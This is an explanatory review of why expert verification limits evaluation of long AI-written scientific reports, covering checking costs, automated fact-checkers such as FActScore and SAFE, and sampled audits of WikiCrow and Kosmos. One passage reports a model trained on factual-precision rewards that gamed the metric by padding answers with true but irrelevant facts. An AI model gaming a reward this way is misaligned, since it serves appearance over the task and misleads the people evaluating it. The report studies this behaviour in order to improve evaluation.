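# Expert verification as a bottleneck in evaluating the factuality of long AI-generated scientific text

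## What checking a long scientific text involves and what it costs

AI systems can now search the web, read what they find, and write long, cited reports on scientific questions. These are usually called deep research reports, and one may contain hundreds of claims, meaning statements that evidence could show to be true or false. People who build or rely on these systems want to know how many of the claims are true. To compare systems, they use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a method for scoring the answers. Scoring takes little work when an answer key or a test program can do it, as with a multiple-choice exam or a piece of code. A new report on the biology of ageing has no answer key, so somebody has to check its claims one at a time. For specialist claims, that person must know the field and have time to search its literature.

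Programs now do much of this checking. An automatic fact-checker, usually a language model with a search engine, retrieves evidence for a claim and labels the claim. But someone first has to measure how often the program's labels are right, normally by comparing them with reference labels, the verdicts that a benchmark treats as correct. People usually produce these reference labels, so automation shifts the demand for experts, who work slowly, without removing it.

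### One sentence, checked by hand

Any report on anti-ageing drugs could say that metformin, a common diabetes drug, extends lifespan in mice. It seems that a careful reader could confirm this claim in a minute or two.

The checker first has to work out what the sentence means. It doesn't give the dose, the sex or strain of the mice, or the age at which treatment begins. "Lifespan" could mean the mean, the median or the maximum. The surrounding paragraphs may fill some of these gaps, so the checker has to read them too. For this reason, *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to verify deep research reports, gives the checker the whole report along with each sentence. It also withholds the label "supported" from a sentence that makes several claims if even one part is contradicted or unresolved.

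The checker next turns to the papers. The obvious one to find is a famous study by Martin-Montalvo and colleagues, "Metformin improves healthspan and lifespan in mice", whose title nearly repeats the claim. A checker in a hurry would stop there and miss that the mice were male and that the result depended on the dose. According to *Translatability of life‐extending pharmacological treatments between different species*, a diet containing 0.1% metformin lengthened mean lifespan by 5.83% in one strain and 4.15% in another, while a diet containing 1% shortened it by 14.4% in the first strain, probably through kidney failure. The review *The goal of geroscience is life extension* also points out this mismatch between the title and the findings.

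Then the checker has to weigh this study against the others. *Longer lifespan in male mice treated with a weakly estrogenic agonist* reports a trial at three sites in which mice ate the 0.1% diet from nine months of age. Median lifespan in males rose by 7%, but a difference at least that large would occur about a third of the time even if the drug had no effect (P = 0.35), and the changes at the three sites were 13%, −1% and 10%. Females did not live longer. *The goal of geroscience is life extension* describes an experiment with the opposite pattern, in which metformin cut the mean lifespan of males by 13.4% and raised that of females by 4.4%. It also mentions a 37.8% gain in mean lifespan among females of another strain. *Translatability of life‐extending pharmacological treatments between different species* gives the same percentage as a gain in "medium" lifespan and omits the animals'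 sex, so the checker has to open the original study to be sure. *Metformin has heterogeneous effects on model organism lifespans*, a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, found no significant association between metformin and lifespan in mice and no significant difference between the sexes.

The checker can only now give a verdict. Huang and colleagues allow "supported" only if the evidence guarantees the claim as written and no equally credible source refutes any part of it. "Contradictory" requires a clear refutation by a reliable source, with no equally strong support on the other side. The metformin sentence is probably "inconclusive", the category between these two, because the evidence conflicts and nobody has resolved the conflict. A specialist could reasonably argue for "contradictory" because of the high-dose result. The sentence would be "supported" if it said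 only that, in one study, a low dose modestly lengthened the lives of male mice of two strains.

This example is fairly easy to check because other people have already written the reviews and the meta-analysis. Most specialist claims lack such sources. When Huang and colleagues checked claims themselves in a pilot, they found that a single difficult one could take hours because the evidence was scattered across several technical sources.

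### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose the AI report cites Martin-Montalvo and colleagues for its sentence about metformin. Someone who says they "checked" the sentence might have checked whether the cited paper exists, whether it supports the claim, whether the wider literature supports the claim, or whether the claim is true. Here the paper exists, but it supports the claim for one dose and undermines it for another. Results in the wider literature conflict, and whether the claim is true probably depends on which mice are tested.

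It is harder to establish that a cited paper does not exist than to establish that it does, which a layperson can usually do. Hempel, Sysawang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, had two experienced reviewers check AI answers to background questions from medical systematic reviews, which gather and appraise the research on a question by a fixed method. One answer, on migraine prevention, cited three works that the reviewers could not find in PubMed, an index of medical literature. A research librarian then searched other databases and could not find them either. The references were plausible because the people named in them were real and had published on the topic.

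Checking citation support means checking whether a cited paper backs a claim. A patient layperson can do this when the claim is simple, for instance when it repeats a statistic from the paper. But a layperson could miss the problem with the metformin study, because its title supports the sentence and seeing the problem requires understanding the doses and the choice of animals.

Huang and colleagues distinguish a claim "supported by a text" from one "supported by scientific consensus". A report can cite a real paper correctly and still mislead, because the paper is outdated or disputed, or because the system picked the one study that supported the claim. Many sentences in a deep research report have no citation because they combine several sources, so checking the citations misses them. To judge a claim against the wider literature, the checker must know roughly what that literature contains,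 including the studies the report left out.

Even a thorough reading of the literature cannot guarantee that a claim is true, because the whole literature can be mistaken and may not address a new prediction. In practice, evaluators treat support in the literature as a proxy for truth. This is reasonable in a settled field but less reliable at the edge of research, where people would most like AI systems to be useful.

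An intelligent generalist with a search engine may not be able to answer the harder questions. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this from much easier material, on topics such as ambulance fees and gift tax. Its benchmark, JSFactCheckBench, contains 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators, who were not subject specialists, judged each claim from web pages that the researchers had selected in advance, about nine per claim. The pages did not settle 29% of the claims, although only two claims had no page at all. A better search would have settled some of the unsettled claims, since a program had written a single query for each, but the annotators were in much the same position as a lay reader looking through a page of search results.

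General scientific education is not enough either. In a pilot by Huang and colleagues, people with PhD-level training in one branch of language-model research worked more slowly and made more mistakes when they checked reports on a neighbouring branch. Professors often missed fine details that current PhD students caught. The researchers then recruited only enrolled students, who checked reports on their own research questions.

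### Factual precision and what it leaves out

The usual summary of a claim-by-claim check is factual precision, the number of supported claims divided by the number checked. If a report makes 100 claims and the checker finds support for 85, its factual precision is 85%.

Factual precision depends on how undecided claims are treated. Niwa and colleagues' annotators labelled 929 claims as supported, 250 as refuted and 559 as undecided. Precision is 53% if all the claims are counted and 79% if the undecided ones are left out.

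Factual precision does not measure what a text omits. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that an answer with one correct fact scores as well as an answer with fifty, and is far easier to produce. When they trained a language model to make fewer factual errors, it exploited gaps of this kind. Asked who Leon Wildes is, an early version replied that he is an immigration attorney and then added many correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding precision alone raised average precision from 45.0% to 69.7%, but an LLM judge (a language model that scores another system's output) preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for the number of supported claims raised precision to 74.5% but lowered the preference rate to 36.9%, because the model padded its answers with true but less relevant statements.

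Recall measures omissions by calculating the share of the relevant facts that an answer includes. Computing it requires a list of everything a good answer should contain, and nobody has such a list for an open scientific question. VeriScore, an automatic fact-checker, instead divides the number of supported claims in an answer by the median number of claims per answer in the dataset. Chen and colleagues reject this method because it can give a recall above 1, and they report the number of supported claims instead. In science, an omission is often the only problem with an answer. A report that described metformin's low-dose result and left out the high-dose one could score 100% if only the claims it made were checked.

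### What people have paid for it

Niwa and colleagues had three annotators each label 1,952 claims, a few of which the researchers later dropped. The 5,856 labels took 294 hours, or about three minutes per label and nine minutes per claim. The contract cost $14,632, or about $2.50 per label and $7.50 per claim.

Those nine minutes are close to a lower limit, because the annotators did no searching, went through the pages in a set order and stopped as soon as they could decide. The researchers also excluded PDF files because documents of several dozen pages would be too expensive to annotate. Scientific papers circulate largely as PDFs, so the nine-minute figure leaves out the slowest part of the job.

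In a study closer to science, Hempel and colleagues' reviewers spent 10 to 30 minutes checking each AI answer to a question from a published systematic review and 15 to 60 minutes on each one from an unpublished review. The answer with the three untraceable citations took 50 to 60 minutes, while most of the others took no more than 30. These were single answers from 2023-era chatbots, mostly without references and much shorter than a deep research report. The reviewers checked them mainly against the systematic review's own answer. Hempel and colleagues call this a practical necessity, because they would otherwise have needed content experts to cover the range of clinical topics. They acknowledge that an AI answer could differ from the review's and still be correct.

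Specialists working without an answer key take about 25 minutes per claim, according to the best available figure. It comes from Huang and colleagues, whose experts spent more than 400 hours on 944 claims. Huang and colleagues paid them about $30 an hour, a rate for PhD students. Labelling by an expert oncologist can cost up to $500 an hour, according to *Metric Match* (2026). At that rate, a 25-minute check costs a little over $200.

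These figures do not look alarming one at a time. The trouble comes from multiplication. Imagine a benchmark that compares 10 systems on 100 questions, with 100 claims in each answer:

- 10 × 100 × 100 = 100,000 claims
- 100,000 claims × 25 minutes ≈ 42,000 hours
- 42,000 hours × $30 ≈ $1.25 million

The hours amount to about twenty-one years of full-time work for one person. The cost covers only one reader per claim, so adding a second independent reader would double it. At the oncologist's rate, even the first reading would cost nearly $21 million.

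The checking also has to be repeated for each new system, because each one writes new text, whereas a multiple-choice test can use the same answer key for every model. In this benchmark, each new system adds 10,000 claims, which take about 4,200 hours to check and cost $125,000. Some old labels might be reusable, since systems presumably repeat well-known facts, but a small change of wording can change the verdict, as the metformin sentence shows.

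Machine marking costs far less than human marking. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for deep research systems, an LLM judge marked 2,304 reports for $629, about 27 cents each. The human comparison covered only 12 reports but took ten annotators with PhD-level training. They made 3,695 judgments on whether a report met a listed requirement. Each judgment had two independent labels, and a third person settled disagreements.

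### How the cost shapes benchmarks

Few benchmark builders have $1.25 million for labels, so they economise, and each economy limits what the resulting score can mean.

One way to reduce the amount of checking is to ask fewer questions. JSFactCheckBench covers 85, drawn at random from a pool of 385, and Niwa and colleagues warn readers not to treat small differences between models as rankings. Comparable collections are no bigger. Niwa and colleagues report that one has 678 claims and part of another has 532 text segments.

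Another option is to check only some of the claims. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts picked five to eight central claims from each report, and Huang and colleagues took 40 sentences per report, favouring important and risky ones. This focuses the effort where errors matter most. Automatic fact-checkers may also need the most scrutiny on central claims, since all six models that Niwa and colleagues tested were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones, by roughly 4 to 12 percentage points. However, the share of supported claims in such a selection does not estimate the factual precision of the whole report, which would require a random or suitably weighted sample.

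Benchmark builders also limit how many experts they use. Huang and colleagues observe that recent benchmarks typically have only one or two per item. A single expert's mistakes go unnoticed. Adding a second helps less than hoped, because in the pilot a second annotator from a slightly different speciality tended to defer to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more correct.

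The choice of fields narrows for the same reason. Four of the five experts in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* were computer scientists and the fifth was a mathematician, probably because computer scientists build these benchmarks and know whom to ask. When a benchmark is broad, the human check often covers only a small part of it. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, a survey by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), describes a benchmark called ResearchQA that spans 75 fields, of which experts validated eight. In another benchmark, SurGE, experts ranked AI-written literature surveys, and their rankings were used to calibrate the structure and content scores. Nobody validated SurGE's separate citation judgments in this way. Those judgments used only titles and abstracts, and a check of that kind could easily pass the metformin citation.

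Some researchers use no human checking at all. Chen and colleagues trained and tested their model with automatic tools and acknowledge that the study "lacks human validation", which they attribute to prohibitive cost. The estimate they cite, from earlier work, is $4 per response. This was too expensive for them, even though it is low compared with the figures for specialist reports. They used different models for training and evaluation to reduce the risk that their own model had merely learned the quirks of one checker. This helps, but different checkers can miss the same errors, and the study has no human labels that would reveal whether they did.

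Working scientists face the same limit outside benchmarks. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. As some stages of research became easier, the bottleneck moved to later ones, such as physical experiments and validation. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall's article for *Scientific American*, reports that about 44% of the scientists in the study said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage in the past two years, and 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. Of those who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. The researchers recruited through online panels, so heavy users of AI may be over-represented,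 and the figures cover all kinds of AI output, not only long reports. Codreanu told Hall that the burden also varies a great deal by field, since formal rules can settle whether a mathematical proof is correct, while testing a predicted protein function requires a laboratory and a living system.

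## FActScore and SAFE: splitting text into single claims and checking each by search

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that most automatic fact-checkers still follow. Its program splits a text into atomic claims, each stating a single fact, looks for evidence on each one, and reports the share that the evidence supports. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) follows the same method but searches the web instead of Wikipedia. Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with the human labels that Min and colleagues had collected, and concluded that the program outperformed the human labelers and cost much less. If this also held for scientific text, it would largely end the shortage of expert checkers.

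### One sentence through the procedure

Suppose an AI report contains the sentence "A diet containing 1% metformin shortened the lives of male mice, probably by causing kidney failure." This is a fair summary of the high-dose result in the metformin literature. The tool begins by asking a language model to break the sentence up, and might get back four claims:

- Metformin shortened the lives of mice.
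- The mice were male.
- The diet contained 1% metformin.
- The mice had kidney failure.

Both methods split text into single claims because sentences often mix truth and error, as 40% of ChatGPT's sentences did in Min and colleagues' data. A rater who gives such a sentence a single verdict must either fail it for one small mistake or use a label like "partly supported", which annotators tend to apply inconsistently.

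Next, each claim has to make sense alone. Nobody can check "The mice were male" without knowing which mice. FActScore has no step for adding such missing context. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, give the example of a claim that "the film" had a certain director, which FActScore can easily mislabel because the claim doesn't identify the film. SAFE has a language model rewrite each claim to add the context. The claim about mice might become "The mice in the metformin lifespan study were male." SAFE also discards claims that the model labels irrelevant to the question.

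The tool then looks for evidence. FActScore takes five passages from the Wikipedia page on the text's subject. SAFE has a language model write Google queries, five per claim by default, and collects the results. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that tools of this kind usually read only the snippet of 20 to 40 tokens (words or parts of words) under each search result, without opening the page.

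A language model compares each claim with the evidence and labels it as supported or not. The answer's factual precision is the share of its claims that the chosen source supports, with every claim weighted equally. A model's FActScore is its mean factual precision over only the prompts it answers.

### What gets lost in the splitting

The four claims about metformin leave out part of the original sentence's meaning. The first claim states the effect without the dose, so it now covers metformin at any dose. A search for it will probably turn up the well-known study in which a low dose lengthened the lives of mice, and the tool may then reject a correct sentence. The claims also omit the word "probably" and the causal link between the kidney failure and the early deaths. If the kidneys had failed only in mice that lived as long as the others, there would still be the same evidence for each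 separate claim, but the original sentence would be false.

A better splitter would keep the dose and the effect in one claim. But a claim that also includes the sex, strain and suspected mechanism is nearly the whole original sentence, and like that sentence it can be partly true and partly false.

Losses of this kind occur even in the examples that Min and colleagues wrote to show the language model how to split sentences. One example sentence describes the astronaut Michael Collins as the back-up command module pilot for the Gemini 7 mission. One of the resulting claims is "He served as the Command Module Pilot for the Gemini 7 mission", which omits "back-up". The same sentence also mentions that Collins joined NASA's third group of astronauts in 1963, and the example splits this into five claims, each a slightly longer version of the one before. If all claims have equal weight, one correct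 fact can therefore count five times.

Min and colleagues gave their human annotators some protection against this problem by instructing them to read each claim in the context of the original sentence. A claim about where Marie Curie worked, for example, would pass only if she worked there at the time the sentence implied. The automatic version receives the claim and the retrieved passages but not the original sentence.

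Two later teams examined SAFE's splitting and found it poor. Wan and colleagues checked one 19-sentence answer by hand and judged 39 of SAFE's 57 claims faulty. Some were opinions, some were empty or ambiguous, and many repeated each other. *VERISCORE* (2024) describes a larger comparison. Three experienced annotators compared SAFE's claims with those of a new splitter for 120 texts. They preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments, and hesitated in 19 of those. Both teams were promoting a rival tool, and one answer is a very small sample, but the preference in the second comparison is too strong to dismiss.

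### Who labelled the biographies

Min and colleagues tested their method by having InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI each write biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT split each text into claims, and human annotators revised the split. Other annotators then labelled every claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. These annotators were freelancers from the hiring site Upwork who listed fact-checking as an expertise and had passed a two-hour qualification test. They earned $15 to $25 an hour, and each biography cost about $4 to check. The scores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web.

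Two people independently labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on the system. Min and colleagues attributed about 70% of the disagreements to claims that were inherently debatable. One such claim was that Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. The title of his Wikipedia page called him an inventor, but he had commercialised the metal detector, which Alexander Graham Bell had invented decades earlier.

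FActScore relies on three assumptions: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Wikipedia pages about people roughly satisfy these assumptions, so biographies were a sensible place to start. The metformin literature badly violates the third, and Min and colleagues warn that their score does not apply where facts are nuanced or debatable, or where sources often conflict.

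FActScore's automatic version came within two percentage points of the human scores with the best variant for each system. But the best variant differed between systems, and the one that worked best for InstructGPT and ChatGPT was off by 9.9 points for PerplexityAI. Someone evaluating a new system would not know in advance which variant to trust.

An automatic tool's average can also be close to the human one when many of its labels are wrong. One variant gave PerplexityAI 71.6%, compared with the human figure of 71.5%, but the variant's F1 score for finding unsupported claims was 51 out of 100. F1 combines the share of unsupported claims that a tool finds with the share of its flagged claims that are in fact unsupported. The variant passed some bad claims and rejected about as many good ones, so the errors cancelled. This may be good enough for ranking systems, but it is little help to a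 scientist who wants to know which sentences in a report are wrong.

Min and colleagues ran one small test on scientific text. They asked ChatGPT to summarise ten papers in natural language processing, their own field, and used an archive of the field's papers as the knowledge source. Their own labels gave a score of 66.2%, and the tool gave 73.6%. Specialists did the labelling, but there were only ten prompts, and each supplied the title of the paper. The test checks whether a summary matches the literature. Finding the relevant papers and weighing them against each other is harder.

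### Whether the machine beats people

SAFE outperformed these annotators in an unequal comparison, because it could search the whole web while Min and colleagues had told the annotators to use only Wikipedia. The annotators were also told to ignore their own knowledge and to mark a claim "not supported" if Wikipedia did not contain it. If a true fact was missing from Wikipedia, an annotator who followed the instructions would reject it, while SAFE could accept it. Both would be correct, because the annotator was judging whether Wikipedia supported the claim and SAFE was judging whether the wider web did.

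It is unclear how much of SAFE's advantage this restriction explains. Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 claims about little-known people that their annotators had marked as unsupported, and found support for three. So the restriction produced some apparent human errors, though probably not most of them. The annotators also made ordinary mistakes, which account for about a fifth of the disagreements between pairs of them.

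Zhao and colleagues ran a fairer test in which three annotators with full internet access each labeled 786 claims from biographies. The annotators agreed well, and their majority verdict served as the reference label. SAFE matched it on 84.5% of the claims and FActScore on 70.0%. FActScore did worse because it checked claims against a single Wikipedia page. It would reject a true claim about a film's director, for example, because the fact was on the film's page and not the actor's.

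In this test, SAFE disagreed with well-equipped annotators on about 120 of the 786 claims. The test cannot show a machine outperforming people, because it treats the annotators' labels as the right answers. Zhao and colleagues' own tool did better than SAFE with fewer searches, reaching 89.3%. It consults Wikipedia first and makes a single Google search only if that fails. They suspect that SAFE's extra searches mostly returned duplicates and distracting material.

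SAFE still costs less than human labeling. Zhao and colleagues measured about $0.49 and 28 minutes per response, while Min and colleagues paid $4 for human labels. The long running time is mostly an engineering problem. Chen and colleagues rebuilt VeriScore, the tool introduced in *VERISCORE*, to run its steps in parallel, which cut the time per response from two minutes to under five seconds.

The evidence supports the fairly narrow conclusion that, on biographies, a program with web search can compete with freelancers confined to Wikipedia. None of these comparisons required specialist knowledge. A search snippet can settle where an actor was born, because that is usually stated in one sentence somewhere, but it is much less likely to settle the effect of a drug at a given dose.

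### SciFactCheck: the same tools on scientific text

Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, applied both kinds of tool to science. Their benchmark, SciFactCheck, contains 2,500 prompts, 500 in each of five broad fields. Each prompt asks for a 200-word paragraph about a concept. The concepts come from highly cited survey papers in four of the fields and from an encyclopedia of philosophy in the arts and humanities.

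An open-source version of FActScore checked 15,000 paragraphs from six models against the survey paper or encyclopedia article, and VeriScore checked them against Google snippets. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.22, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated.

This is more worrying because both tools worked from the same extracted claims, so the splitting cannot explain the difference. Abu Ahmad and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to the evidence. A survey paper may not cover a true claim, while a web search may find support for it in a poor source. For the arts and humanities, VeriScore drew on Facebook more often than any other site. The tools also use different language models to judge the evidence and different formulas for the final score, which must account for some of the gap.

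To find out which score to believe, the researchers ran a pilot in which human annotators checked 958 claims by two models about 50 concepts. They recruited two annotators for each field, all unpaid volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree in that field. Of the ten, three had a bachelor's degree, five a master's and two a doctorate. The annotators first decided whether a claim was scientifically check-worthy, meaning a scientific statement definite enough to check. If it was, they judged whether the reference material supported it.

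The table gives the share of claims on which the two sides agreed, with Cohen's kappa in brackets. Kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is 0 when the two sides agree as often as chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly.

| Field | Two people: worth checking? | Two people: supported? | FActScore version and people | VeriScore and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 69% (0.31) | 72% (0.39) | 58% (−0.02) | 72% (0.40) |
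| Life sciences | 84% (0.36) | 85% (0.57) | 67% (0.13) | 79% (0.32) |
| Physical sciences and mathematics | 86% (0.43) | 61% (0.28) | 56% (0.05) | 68% (0.34) |
| Social and behavioural sciences | 72% (0.24) | 69% (0.19) | 61% (0.04) | 68% (0.20) |
| Arts and humanities | 76% (0.17) | 73% (0.06) | 62% (0.06) | 58% (0.10) |
| All fields | 77% (0.29) | 72% (0.30) | 61% (0.05) | 69% (0.27) |

The FActScore version agreed with people barely more often than chance would predict. VeriScore did better, but the annotators had VeriScore's own snippets as reference material. Some of its advantage may come from this shared evidence, as Abu Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge.

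The tools' results in the table partly reflect disagreement among the annotators. VeriScore agreed with the annotators about as often as they agreed with each other, and more often in the physical sciences. When two annotators reach the same verdict on 72% of claims, even a very good tool cannot score much higher against them. Agreement was lowest on a set of 20 claims about AI models that generate video. Both annotators considered all 20 worth checking, but they agreed on whether the evidence supported the claim in only three cases.

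The annotators also disagreed about which claims to check. Both considered 654 of the 958 claims check-worthy, and the figures for their agreement on factuality cover only those. In engineering, both considered barely half the claims check-worthy. One disputed example was "Silver nanoparticles provide superior antibacterial coatings for medical implants." The claim lacks a point of comparison, and only one annotator was willing to check it. This matters for every score based on split claims, because a tool that counts vague claims will give the same text a different factual precision than a tool that drops them.

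The annotators' degrees did not always match the claims. Those in the life sciences were supposed to judge medical topics, but because of errors by the paper classifier, their topics also included polypropylene and a solid electrolyte of a kind used in batteries. Better-matched specialists might have agreed more, but we can't tell from this pilot. With only two people per field, we also can't tell whether disagreement came from hard claims or a badly matched pair.

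These doubts also affect the study's main result. Abu Ahmad and colleagues conclude that models trained further on scientific papers are less reliable than the general models they started from. The median score on the FActScore version was 0.632 for the scientific models and 0.667 for the general ones. On VeriScore, the medians were 0.600 and 0.647. It is somewhat reassuring that both tools score the general models higher, but gaps this small are hard to interpret when the scores agree so weakly with people's judgments.

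### What newer checkers change

Wan and colleagues built FaStFact to improve both the splitting of text into claims and the evidence used to check them. It extracts claims from blocks of several sentences to keep more context and avoid repetition. The model that extracts the claims also gives each one a preliminary label, and the tool skips the search if the model's confidence is above a threshold. For the remaining claims, it fetches whole web pages and picks out the relevant passages.

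Skipping the search saves money but seems risky in science, because a language model is likely to be most confident about statements that appeared often in its training data, such as "metformin extends lifespan in mice."

Wan and colleagues tested FaStFact on 400 labelled answers, mostly to general questions, including biographies and requests for advice. The average score was 0.792 from human labels, 0.780 from FaStFact and 0.960 from SAFE. FaStFact's label for individual claims (supported, unsupported or irrelevant) matched the annotators' label 92.9% of the time. The annotators seem to have started from FaStFact's own list of claims, since the results include counts of how many they removed, added, revised or left alone. That would favour FaStFact in any comparison with a tool that splits text differently. The test also provides little evidence about specialist claims, because few of the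 questions call for a specialist.

High agreement is easy to reach when most claims are true. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) matched the claims from this collection to their original sentences, and 4,098 of the 5,020 labelled sentences were supported. A program that approved everything would be right 82% of the time. The share of unsupported claims that a tool accepts is a more useful measure, and Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reported it for the same collection in *EAVer*. SAFE accepted 65.6% of the unsupported claims, and FActScore accepted 47.4%. Zheng and colleagues' own tool, which groups related claims and reuses the evidence it finds, accepted 35.9%. An expert who read only the claims flagged by one of these tools would miss at least a third of the errors.

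ElementCheck, Wang and colleagues' tool, mostly avoids splitting sentences. It draws a graph of the things each sentence connects, such as a drug and an effect. If the graph is compact and in one piece, the tool checks the sentence as it stands. If not, it checks the connections separately, rewrites the unresolved ones as fuller claims, and searches again. The metformin sentence would probably be simple enough to check whole, with its dose, "probably" and causal link intact.

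The gain is modest. Wang and colleagues compared three tools on 2,468 sentences that all three had covered. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a tool's accuracy across the labels so that it cannot score well by approving everything. With three labels (supported, refuted, not enough information), ElementCheck reached 57%, VeriScore 52% and FaStFact 48%, where guessing would give 33%. With two labels (supported or not), ElementCheck and VeriScore both reached about 74%.

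Specialists contributed to the testing of ElementCheck indirectly, through labels from two existing benchmarks, with 160 answers on catalysis and 69 on vaccine adjuvants, the ingredients that strengthen a vaccine's effect. Wang and colleagues themselves recruited two computer science PhD students, who checked only whether claims matched their source sentences. With the language model that gave it the best overall results, ElementCheck's balanced accuracy was 74% on adjuvants and 63% on catalysis, where guessing would give 50%. The catalysis labels are less certain because experts had marked the erroneous sentences and Wang and colleagues counted all the others as supported, including any with errors the experts had overlooked. The answers in both sets average under 140 words, far shorter than the deep research reports on which Huang and colleagues tested SAFE and similar tools.

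## WikiCrow and Kosmos: scientists check a sample of sentences

Specialists can also check an AI system's text themselves if they check only part of it. In a sampled audit, researchers draw statements at random from the system's output, hide where each one came from, and ask specialists to label it. The researchers then use the share labeled as supported to estimate the share of supported statements in all of the system's output.

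Sampling saves work because the precision of the estimate depends on how many statements people check, and hardly at all on how many the system wrote. If 80% of a system's statements are true, a random sample of 100 will usually give a figure within about 8 percentage points of that, whether the system wrote ten thousand statements or a million. At 25 minutes per statement and $30 an hour, those 100 checks take about 42 hours and cost $1,250. Halving the margin of error would quadruple the cost, because it takes four times as many checks.

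### WikiCrow against Wikipedia

*Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) compares an AI system, WikiCrow, with human writers by checking a sample of statements from each. WikiCrow searches scientific papers and writes cited, Wikipedia-style articles about human genes. The researchers had it write articles on 240 genes that already had a full Wikipedia article. They then drew 500 statements from each set of articles, matched by gene so that neither set had the easier genes.

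To hide the statements' origin, the researchers removed the web formatting, replaced all the references with random numbers in a single style, and shuffled the two sets together. An evaluator might still have recognised WikiCrow's prose. The four evaluators, all expert researchers, graded 375 statements for $10 each, with a possible $10 bonus. They had to work through their lists in order, and the researchers running the study discarded any grades after a gap, since people who skip statements may be picking the easy ones.

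The evaluators recorded whether each statement had a citation and whether the cited source supported it, which gives three possible labels:

| | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Statements graded | 189 | 186 |
| Statements counted | 171 | 169 |
| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited but unsupported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |

The 35 statements that drop out are probably those the evaluators marked "not applicable", for instance because they couldn't get hold of the source.

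These figures measure citation support, not truth. Of WikiCrow's 23 unsupported statements, Skarlinski and colleagues classified 12 as faulty reasoning, such as overstating a source, and 10 as poor attribution, where another listed source probably did support the statement. For Wikipedia's 42, the counts were 26 and 16, respectively. A statement could contain several sentences, and one unsupported sentence made the whole statement count as unsupported, so the share of individual sentences with support is probably higher than 83%.

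How the sample is drawn can also change the result. In an earlier study of WikiCrow, the group found fewer unsupported statements in both WikiCrow and Wikipedia. That study used only single sentences with one source each, and its selection favoured longer and better Wikipedia articles.

Two or more evaluators graded 40 of the statements, and they agreed on 31 (77.5%). That is not very high for a task that only required comparing a statement with the source it cited. But the evaluators didn't know whether a statement came from WikiCrow or Wikipedia, so their mistakes probably affected both about equally. The finding that WikiCrow beat Wikipedia is therefore more reliable than the percentage for either one.

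Skarlinski and colleagues also worried about letting evaluators see a system's reasoning. Another of their systems, ContraCrow, looks for claims in biology papers that other papers contradict. Experts who read its reasoning agreed with 70% of 100 contradictions it had flagged. The researchers then gave experts 30 claims and the passages ContraCrow had used, without its reasoning. These experts agreed with ContraCrow on 60% of the claims on average, and with each other on 76%. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, because the 30 claims included some that ContraCrow had not flagged. Still, the drop is a good reason to hide a system's reasoning from the people checking its conclusions.

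### GPT-4 on gene sets

Biologists often end an experiment with a list of genes that behave alike, and must then work out what those genes have in common. Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, had GPT-4 write short essays on such lists. Four scientists checked 403 sentences from the essays on 20 gene sets. They found published evidence for every stated fact in 354 sentences, or 88%. The study had no human-written essays for comparison, so there was no need to hide who wrote each one.

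The reviewers searched a public gene database and then PubMed, and counted a fact as unverified if they found nothing after about ten minutes. Specialist claims often take longer to check, so the reviewers probably marked some true statements as unverified.

Only 15 of the 49 failed sentences misstated a gene's function. For example, GPT-4 wrote that the gene WDTC1 helps to regulate the cell cycle and cell death, when its known role is in the formation of fat tissue. The other 34 sentences were speculation, such as the claim that the gene REN "may be affected by vesicular trafficking processes". Nobody could confirm this, but it isn't exactly an error. Leaving out the speculative sentences would raise the score from 88% to 96%.

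Hu and colleagues built a separate GPT-4 tool that added citations to the finished essays. The reviewers judged that the cited paper's title or abstract supported the text for 383 of 489 citations. They did not systematically read the full papers, which may have supported the text for some of the other 22%.

### How scientists checked Kosmos

Edison Scientific released Kosmos in November 2025. It is an "AI scientist", a system that does research as well as writing about it. A user supplies a dataset and a research question. Kosmos then runs for up to 12 hours, analysing the data and reading about 1,500 papers, and writes reports in which every statement cites either a paper or its own code. Two of the scientists who supervised the WikiCrow study also supervised the Kosmos study.

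Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports, which they call representative without explaining how they chose them. Outside scientists labelled each statement as supported or refuted. They could read the report for context and had the dataset, but the researchers withheld the code and papers that Kosmos had cited. What the evaluators did next depended on the type of statement:

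- For a statement based on data analysis, they analysed the data themselves. Their numbers did not have to match exactly.
- For a statement about the literature, they searched for evidence themselves.
- For a synthesis statement, which interprets results or combines them with the literature, they judged whether it followed from the rest of the report.

Overall, 79.4% of the statements were accurate. The figures were 85.5% for data analysis, 82.1% for literature and 57.9% for synthesis.

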